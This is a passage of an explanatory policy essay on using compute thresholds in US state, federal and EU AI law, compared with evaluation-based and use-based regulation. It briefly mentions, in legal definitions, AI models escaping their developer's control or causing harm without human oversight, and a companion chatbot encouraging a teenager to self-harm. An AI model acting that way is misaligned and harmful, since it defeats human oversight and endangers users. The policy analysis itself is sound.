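# Compute thresholds as a transparency tool in AI regulation, alongside data-based evaluation

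## Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the threshold have legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a public office. US President Joe Biden set a threshold by executive order in October 2023, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU and state laws remain in place.

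These laws use computation (usually shortened to "compute"), the amount of arithmetic behind a model, as a proxy for what the model can do and what might go wrong with it, because both are hard to measure directly. Compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities and a much poorer guide to how a product built on it treats the people who use it. People therefore disagree about whether these rules are worth having, and whether regulators should look instead at measured evidence about each system, such as test results and records of harm.

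### FLOP and training compute

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. To train one, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and software adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve slightly. Both the predictions and the adjustments require arithmetic. A single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train the model.

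FLOP is a count of operations. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS or FLOP/s, for operations per second. The two are easy to mix up, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, expands the term in the statutes as operations per second. The laws' thresholds apply to the total number of operations, so a developer who trains a model slowly on few chips reaches the same total as one who trains it quickly on many.

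Compute totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten, which makes the differences between them easy to underestimate. A threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high as one of 10^25 and a thousand times as high as one of 10^23.

There are two common ways to arrive at the number. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the right figure is the number of active parameters.

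The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that it reaches in practice. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second formula gives a similar total with round numbers. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, ran at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 3.8 × 10^25 in about 69 days.

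That total is nearly four times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. A model of this size passes the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through Meta's training run. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

Outsiders can check a model's compute total only when the developer publishes the inputs. Otherwise, they have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public list of estimates, had three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. These counts are best read as minimums, because it is hard to tell whether a model is above a threshold when its developer discloses nothing about its size or hardware.

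### Which training goes into the total

Developers now train models in several stages. After a long first run on general text, they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens the behavior that scores well. If a law counted only the compute used in the first run, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving training into the later stages.

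California, New York and Illinois closed that gap in the same words. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The same rule is in the definitions now in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three count "integer or floating-point operations", so the total also includes arithmetic on whole numbers.

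The laws are less clear about a small firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's model that is already above the 10^26 threshold. Under a literal reading of the rule about later training, the original run counts, so the small firm now has a frontier model. But California and New York define a *frontier developer* as a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that the firm must have used the computing power itself. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, without that phrase. The narrower reading seems better, though the definitions do not expressly settle the question.

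The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute behind a model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. A company often cannot know the original figure. For the largest models, the fallback is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

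None of these thresholds includes the computation a model uses to answer people's questions, even though that computation can grow very large for a popular product.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the state laws

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The reports were to cover the training, the protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so that the rule would also cover smaller, specialised tools in a sensitive field. Both thresholds were to apply only until the department set its own. Companies covered by the order had to report to the government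 but did not need its permission to train or release a model.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS found that the order's 10^26 threshold remains the reference point for most state bills and that it also served as a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, who settled on a threshold ten times lower.

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and fine-tuned models at 10^25 operations and $10 million. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold, drops the cost test and imposes much lighter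 duties, mostly about disclosure.

New York made a similar change within a single law. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also had the $100 million cost test, plus a lower tier for distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with one whose definitions match California's almost word for word. Summaries of the act from 2025 often describe tests that are no longer in it.

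| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No cost or revenue test | Signed 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Providers can contest the label; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Duties apply from 2 August 2025 | In force; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
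| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication only | Model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Guidelines of 18 July 2025 | Guidelines current but not binding; the duties behind them are in force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same revenue tier | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
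| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same revenue tier | Signed July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The lower of the two European thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, helps a company work out whether its model is general-purpose, and so whether it must provide basic documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and link 10^23 to a model with about one billion parameters and a large amount of data. By the six-times formula, that is roughly 17 trillion tokens. Under the guidelines, the Commission would not treat a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP and produces text, because it can do just one narrow task. Conversely, a model below 10^23 that turns out to be broadly capable does count.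 At the upper threshold, the law presumes that a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones, but the provider may argue otherwise.

Legislators amended the EU's AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service last updated in October 2026. Part of the law already applies, including the duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and Llama 3.1 405B is old enough to be one of them.

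California's law has been in force for almost a year. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), duties including transparency reports and incident reporting began in January 2026, and a handful of others, mostly reports by state offices, begin in 2027. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they still identify frontier models, but the legislature would have to make any change to the threshold.

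Illinois has the most staggered schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, but the statute delays two of the main duties on large developers, publishing a safety framework and having a yearly independent audit, until 2028. The paragraph on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably takes effect on the general date in 2027.

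### Three aims that the debate mixes

People who argue about compute thresholds are often arguing about different goals. California's legislature included three of these goals in the opening findings of SB 53, and they are easy to confuse.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) aims, as its title suggests, to let the public and the state know what companies are building. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of the bill, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.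 A transparency rule should then be judged by whether anyone learned something useful from it that they would not have learned otherwise, even if it changes no products.

Consumer protection law guards the users of a product, and other people it affects, against deception, unsafe design and unfair treatment. The findings of SB 53 mention consumers once, in a sentence about aligning incentives, and the duties that follow mostly concern other matters. A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, or a screening tool that rejects job applicants because of their age, could do serious damage while running on a model well below the 10^26 threshold. Even above the threshold, neither would fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers events such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control of a model in which someone is hurt. These harms are outside the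 law's intended scope, but other law still applies. New York's version states that its duties add to existing ones and take away no rights or remedies that people already have.

The aim of preventing catastrophe shaped the laws' definitions. In all three states, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. Disclosure alone does not stop any of these, and according to California's findings, collective safety will also depend partly on the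 care developers take. Beyond disclosure, the law requires a large developer to comply with its published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework.

The EU's rules for the largest models also cover large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. CSIS notes that a single death can count as a "serious incident" under these rules, while American definitions of catastrophe start above 50 deaths. European rules with a compute trigger therefore extend further into consumer protection than American ones, although both leave out harmful products built on small models.

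The strength of an objection to a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold of 10^26 misses companion chatbots, which is a serious flaw if it is meant to protect consumers, but matters much less if it is meant to let a state office know which companies are training the largest models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, describes the three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and they should mainly be judged on how well they provide that oversight.

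### What data-based evaluation means

The main alternative to counting operations is data-based evaluation, which judges an AI system by measured evidence about it: test results, audits, and data on its use and the harm it does. "Data" here means evidence about the finished system, not its training data.

Different kinds of evidence become available at different times. A developer or an outside laboratory can test a model before release, for instance by scoring its answers to questions relevant to making a pathogen, or by having testers try to provoke behaviour that the developer meant to prevent. An audit is a check of a company's records and practices against a standard. In the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, the auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, not on whether the model is safe. Data on use and harm, such as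 complaints, incident reports and figures on who uses a product and for how long, become available only once people are using it. Compute differs from all of these because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is not yet a model to test.

Rules about evaluation also differ in how much depends on the result. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, but it is a disclosure rule and sets no score that a model must reach. The EU goes further by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they identify. An evaluation-based rule, as defined here, is one in which the duty depends on what the tests or records show. For example, a model that fails a test for help with weapons might be barred from sale until its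 developer fixes the fault. California may move in that direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards set by the state and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, but these would need new law.

A use-based rule applies to a system based on its purpose, such as hiring or companionship, whatever the size of the underlying model. Its coverage doesn't depend on a compute count or a test score. The rule may still require evaluation once it applies, such as a yearly check of a hiring tool for bias. Many proposals to protect consumers from AI combine use-based coverage with evaluation in this way.

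## The case for compute thresholds as a trigger for disclosure

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree with their critics that compute is a poor measure of danger. But developers release far more models than a public office could examine, and the office has to choose which ones to ask about before it has test results or complaints to go on. Defenders argue that the office can base that choice on a rough number that is available early, provided that little else depends on it.

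*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this argument in the most detail. Heim and Koessler were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford at the time. Heim later co-wrote a law journal article and a study for the European Commission on the same subject, so much of the academic case comes from a small group of authors.

### Why compute rather than something else

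Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute. The most important, and by their own account the most disputed, is that it tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's *loss* (its error at predicting text) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, which makes its failures more serious.

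This reasoning links compute to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk, and each link is imperfect. To take invented figures, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the Commission, that the link between compute and capability has since weakened. Heim also co-wrote that study, which has the same main title as his paper with Koessler.

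Compute is also easy to calculate, and it gives a single number that anyone can compare across models. The quality of training data has no agreed unit, and standard tests of ability go out of date.

There is still no standard way to measure compute, but Heim and Koessler thought the exact method hardly mattered, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 50 percent measurement error equals about three and a half months of growth. An error of that size is tolerable in a rough filter, but it still matters to a company whose model is near the threshold.

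Heim and Koessler also wanted to count only the long first training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to its compute. The EU and the American states chose to count later training too. By 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model. They cited an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, used about 20 percent of its compute budget after the first run. Training compute is therefore harder to calculate than when Heim and Koessler wrote, and the choice of what to include matters more.

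A stronger argument for compute is that companies can estimate it before the model exists. Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan them carefully. A regulator could then ask how a company will protect the model's weights while there is still time to prevent a theft. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final run begins that a model will cross the threshold. They add that the information available then may be of limited use for assessing risk, because the model has not been trained yet. Early notice mainly helps a regulator prepare. Erben and colleagues suggest a first filing when the company commits its chips, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final.

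Compute also tracks how much a developer spends. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rather optimistic chip rental price of $1.80 an hour and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in this range spares most universities and small firms without a separate test of company size, although falling chip prices will gradually bring more of them into scope. They argue that developers can deliberately stay below a threshold, but that cutting compute without improving their methods generally produces a weaker model.

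Finally, outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler also rated training compute against ten other measures. The ratings, some of which appear below, are their own first-pass judgements, not experimental results.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of gaming | Known before training? | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
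| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes | Medium |
| Expert estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |
| Actual harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium |

Compute is rated best for convenience but only middling for its link to risk. Actual harm is strongly linked to risk but inconvenient to use, since nobody can count it until it has happened. Compute therefore has an advantage for choosing whom to question before release. It loses most of that advantage for deciding whether a product on the market treats people badly, because by then the product has users and perhaps complaints.

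### The initial filter

Heim and Koessler conclude from these features that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess the risks. The safeguards the company needs should then depend on the results. A regulator could require some precautions, such as strong cybersecurity, from the start, but the company should be able to drop them if it shows that the model does not need them.

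This reflects a general rule that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and less final the duties it triggers should be. Heim and Koessler allow an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a handful of rich companies. They would accept such a threshold, for example, to decide which large cloud companies must verify their customers' identities.

In their view, the EU's AI Act fits this approach fairly well because a provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. The Act's duty to reduce risks could go beyond what compute alone can justify, but they read the law as allowing the required measures to depend on test results.

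Other fields use filters of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and only then studies the ecological risk in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. These comparisons support the two-stage design better than they support the choice of compute. A contaminant's concentration measures the harmful substance itself, and a platform's user count measures how many people are exposed to it, while compute measures only an input to making the product.

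*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and a third colleague from the Institute for Law & AI wrote it with Heim. They describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want lawmakers to pair it with a way of updating the number.

Much of their article explains why capability tests can't easily serve as the first stage. Nobody can test a model before it exists. It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. Different evaluators may choose different tests and reach different conclusions, and outside testers need far more access to models than companies have been willing to give. The article argues that testing should happen after a model crosses the compute threshold, or serve as a second way to bring a model under the law when its compute is below the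 threshold.

They also see a use for compute figures in court, even where no law sets a threshold. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may have to decide whether the developer could have foreseen it. A very large training run would suggest that the developer should have expected powerful and possibly dangerous abilities. A record of compute could therefore help the injured person's case, although it would be only one factor among several.

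The AI policy publication Transformer made the argument for a wider audience in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in October 2024, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed California's first bill. The article focuses on abilities that no model had yet but that the next generation might have, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. It argues that if those abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, regulators should require tests of all models above a compute threshold and restrict only those with worrying results. If the tests find nothing, regulators can raise the threshold.

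The article concedes that thresholds are "poorly suited" to problems such as non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias, which need other rules. Heim and Koessler agree. They would address bias in hiring or education through rules for those uses, and copyright and privacy through rules for all general-purpose models. They think most rules in a full system of AI law should not depend on compute.

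Transformer also argues that dropping thresholds would hurt startups, because regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model. This is a good reply to people who want to test all models for dangerous abilities, but it is weaker against those who want rules for particular uses, since a law on companion chatbots can exclude most models without a compute threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, treats all thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Most risks rise gradually, so a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations is probably about as risky as one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 imposes legal duties only on the developer of the second. That unfairness is easy to accept if the duty is to publish a document.

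### Cheap duties and expensive ones

A compute threshold will cover some harmless models, and these false positives waste less money when the legal duty is inexpensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 models are above a threshold and 5 of them are dangerous. If the law requires a disclosure that costs $0.5 million per model, companies spend $47.5 million on the 95 harmless ones. If it instead delays every release, at a cost of $50 million per model, the waste is $4.75 billion, a hundred times as much, even though the threshold is equally inaccurate.

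Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. The disclosure would add less than 1 percent to that cost, and the delay would add about 70 percent.

A two-stage system falls in between. Suppose all 100 companies make the disclosure and also test their models, at $2 million each. The tests catch all five dangerous models and wrongly flag five harmless ones, and only those ten face the delay. The money spent on harmless models is $47.5 million for disclosure, $190 million for tests and $250 million for delays, a total of $487.5 million, or about a tenth of the cost of delaying every model. The saving is worthwhile only if the tests do catch the dangerous models.

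Heavy duties based on compute may still be justified in some cases. In the example, delaying all 100 releases costs $5 billion, or $1 billion for each dangerous model, so the delay is worthwhile if it prevents more than $1 billion in expected harm per dangerous model. People who fear a catastrophe may well think it does. They would still have reason to prefer the two-stage system, but much less if they didn't trust the tests.

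Calling the $47.5 million a waste is also a little unfair, because nobody knows in advance which 95 models are harmless, and disclosure is partly meant to find out. However, the example leaves out the regulator's own costs, and a hundred reports would be of little use if no one had time to read them.

The example also leaves out false negatives, the dangerous models that fall below the threshold. No duty triggered by the threshold applies to them, however strict it is. But a cheap duty makes it affordable to lower the threshold and catch more of them. In the example, covering another 100 models would cost $50 million with the disclosure duty and $5 billion with the delay.

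### Whether anyone can check the number

Heim and Koessler claim that outsiders can verify compute, largely because the cloud companies that rent out chips know how many a customer used and for how long. These companies can report this without seeing the customer's training data or model design.

So far, independent verification of reported compute is mostly a possibility. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary scheme, and found that all three relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed all their relevant training runs.

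Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, also rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records can be used now, but each provider sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover companies that train in their own data centres. Software that recognises AI training from patterns such as power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in settings where customers cooperate.

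The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), chips could produce digitally signed records of the computation in a training run, which a regulator could compare with the developer's report. Some current chips have counters for operations, but their makers built them for debugging. Ansari rates secure meters as still needing research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for the chips to become common. Even if work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the chips would become common in late 2031 at the earliest.

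Developers can also honestly report different compute figures for the same training run, depending on whether they count repeated calculations. Chips often repeat a calculation during training instead of storing its result, which saves memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula would be at 1.2 × 10^26 by a count of the operations the chips performed, so it would be below California's threshold by the first method and above it by the second.

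As an inexpensive remedy, Erben and colleagues propose requiring both estimates and investigating large gaps between them. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and keeping a register of large computing clusters, so that a regulator knows which companies can train a very large model. But they doubt that regulators can check everything without new laws or international agreements, and they note that the Commission's power to demand data from cloud companies is unclear.

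How much this matters again depends on the duty. Transformer argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, because it might get caught. That guess about incentives is reasonable when an honest answer only requires the company to publish a safety framework, but less convincing when it would delay the release by months. The reliance on self-reported figures is therefore another reason to keep the duties light, at least until someone can check the figures. Still, Pistillo and colleagues are right that a threshold will not work if regulators cannot tell who has crossed it.

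### What a regulator learns from the figure

Suppose a company reports only that it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The regulator then knows which company to contact and that the model is probably among the more capable ones. It also knows that the company has a great deal of money or computing power, since the final training run alone would cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

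A regulator learns little about the model itself from its training compute. A model with twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and half as many training tokens would have the same total, although it would need about twice the computation to produce each word. The total also leaves out what the training data contained, what the model refuses to do, who uses it and whether it has hurt anyone. It doesn't include the computation a system uses after training to work through a problem, which can also make the system more capable. For that reason, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers thresholds useful for a first screening but not enough to govern a model once it is in use.

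The compute figure is more useful alongside other information. Several reports from the same company would show how quickly it is scaling up. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing reported compute with test scores and investigating models that do unusually well for the compute reported. Such a score might mean that the company misreported its compute or found a much more efficient way to train. A regulator would want to know about either, but would need both the test results and the compute figure to notice.

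## The case that compute says little about harm to consumers

Critics who care mainly about consumers argue that whether an AI product hurts people depends on what it does, who uses it and how its maker designed it, and that the amount of compute used to train it reveals little about any of these. Some of these critics would still keep compute thresholds as one trigger among several, and object mostly to how much attention legislators give them.

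### Use, users and training data

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare two groups of drivers. Careful, experienced people drive Ford F-150 pickup trucks down a narrow city street at 10 miles an hour, while inexperienced teenagers drive small Fiats at 90. The trucks are bigger and more powerful, but the Fiats are far more dangerous. Frazier, a legal researcher at the University of Texas, and Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, think AI is similar, in that a small model in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a large one that never leaves a research lab. Many common problems, such as bias, invented facts and disinformation, arise in models well below the compute thresholds.

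The comparison is fair, but road law also has rules about size. Drivers of heavy trucks need a special licence, partly because a heavy truck does more damage in a crash than a lighter vehicle at the same speed. Speed limits and truck licences deal with different parts of the problem, and a state can have both.

Frazier and Reddie also warn that thresholds might lead companies to move their training to countries with laxer rules, or to turn to efficient but less transparent models. Strict thresholds, they add, could hold back large models for climate research or public health. These worries are weaker where companies only have to disclose information, and moving training abroad would not help a company that wants to sell in the EU, whose rules apply wherever the training took place.

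They propose training data as a better guide to risk. A model learns the statistical patterns in its training data, and its answers become less reliable for cases unlike that data, a problem known as distribution shift. Their example is a clinic in rural sub-Saharan Africa that analyses patient records using a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. They argue that fine-tuning can only partly correct such a mismatch, but say this needs more research.

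Under the proposal, developers would disclose whether the training data suits the intended use, where it came from, how old it is, and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry body, like the one that puts age ratings on video games in the United States, could use these disclosures to rate models for particular uses. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do the same job, and auditors would check that the ratings matched real use.

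This "data-centric" governance differs from data-based evaluation, despite the similar name, because it looks at training data, which is an input like compute, though a more informative one. A regulator who learns that a diagnostic tool's records all came from one continent knows where to test it next, which a compute total would not show. But training data would be less informative about a companion chatbot, where much depends on how the product keeps people talking and what it does when a teenager mentions suicide. Frazier and Reddie's argument about use is therefore stronger than their argument about training data.

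They also accept that compute could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses, which is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler defend. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of a regulator's effort should go into the filter.

### Asylum claims and welfare fraud

Some of the most serious decisions about people need very little computation. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, Van der Geest (2025) imagines a government that uses a relatively small language model to screen asylum applications. Biased or opaque reasoning could lead officials to refuse someone protection or keep a family apart. To use invented numbers, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of California's threshold and below even the EU's lower one.

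Van der Geest, of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, also gives the real case of the Dutch tax agency, which used a fairly simple risk-profiling algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm took account of income and dual nationality. The agency wrongly pursued families for debts. Some families were separated, and some people it wrongly flagged died by suicide.

The Dutch case is strong evidence that a simple system can ruin lives, but weaker evidence against compute thresholds, because nobody would expect a law on the largest general-purpose models to cover a risk-scoring program. Much of the harm came from what officials did with the scores. That fits van der Geest's view that regulators should examine the whole setting, including who makes the final decision and whether the person affected can challenge it.

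Both essays give an incomplete picture of European law. Frazier and Reddie say the AI Act labels some general-purpose models "high-risk" because of their presumed capabilities, often inferred from compute. In the Act, "high-risk" mainly describes uses, including hiring, education and the examination of asylum applications, whatever the size of the model. The label for models above 10^25 FLOP is "systemic risk". Van der Geest discusses only the systemic-risk rules. Her hypothetical asylum tool would fall below the compute threshold, but the Act's use-based rules would cover it once they take effect. The criticism is more accurate for the United States, which has no federal equivalent of the high-risk list.

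Defenders of thresholds reply that they never meant thresholds to address these harms, and the record in California supports them. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, lawmakers acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that this may require another law, but they are still concerned there with catastrophe rather than unfair treatment. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature quotes the bill's author as saying it "only focuses on well-resourced AI companies" at the frontier. Heim and Koessler, and Transformer, likewise wanted separate rules for problems such as bias.

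This is a good answer to the claim that the thresholds fail to serve their intended purpose, but it does not fully answer van der Geest, whose complaint is partly about priorities. She thinks the focus on compute comes from a preoccupation with speculative threats to humanity, at the expense of people whom simpler systems already harm. She would still let legislators use compute as one input among many, alongside capability tests, assessments of a system's effects on people, and specific requirements for fields such as health care, criminal justice and finance.

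### How much computation a harmful campaign needs

Small models can also help criminals. In January 2026 a team of researchers published estimates of the computation needed for four kinds of harmful campaign: targeted email fraud, political disinformation, fraud with cloned voices, and sexual extortion with fake images. They based each campaign on real events and asked whether someone could run it with small, freely available models.

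The researchers first ran models for text, images and speech on a data-centre chip and measured how many operations each output took and how much data moved through the chip's memory. They then estimated how fast a computer would have to work:

required speed = operations per item × number of items ÷ time available

Nobody knows the exact values for a real campaign, so the researchers ran many simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and kept the middle 95 percent of the results. They then multiplied the upper limit by ten to allow for steps they had left out, and divided the lower limit by ten to allow for more efficient software. Nearly all the campaigns could still run on consumer hardware.

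A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to write one token, at roughly two operations per parameter. Ten million tokens, enough to fill dozens of long novels, would take 1.4 × 10^17 operations. A computer that sustained 10^13 operations per second would finish in about four hours.

The researchers also estimated the computation behind ordinary work in business and science. Converted to FLOP, their figures are:

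| Ordinary task | Estimated computation |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP |
| Screening email for fraud at an organisation of 1,000 people for eight hours | 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP |

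The email figure looks too low. The researchers assumed 100 emails per person and 100 tokens per email, which is 10 million tokens for 1,000 people, but they used 800,000 in their calculation. The corrected figure is about 10^16 FLOP, which if anything helps their argument.

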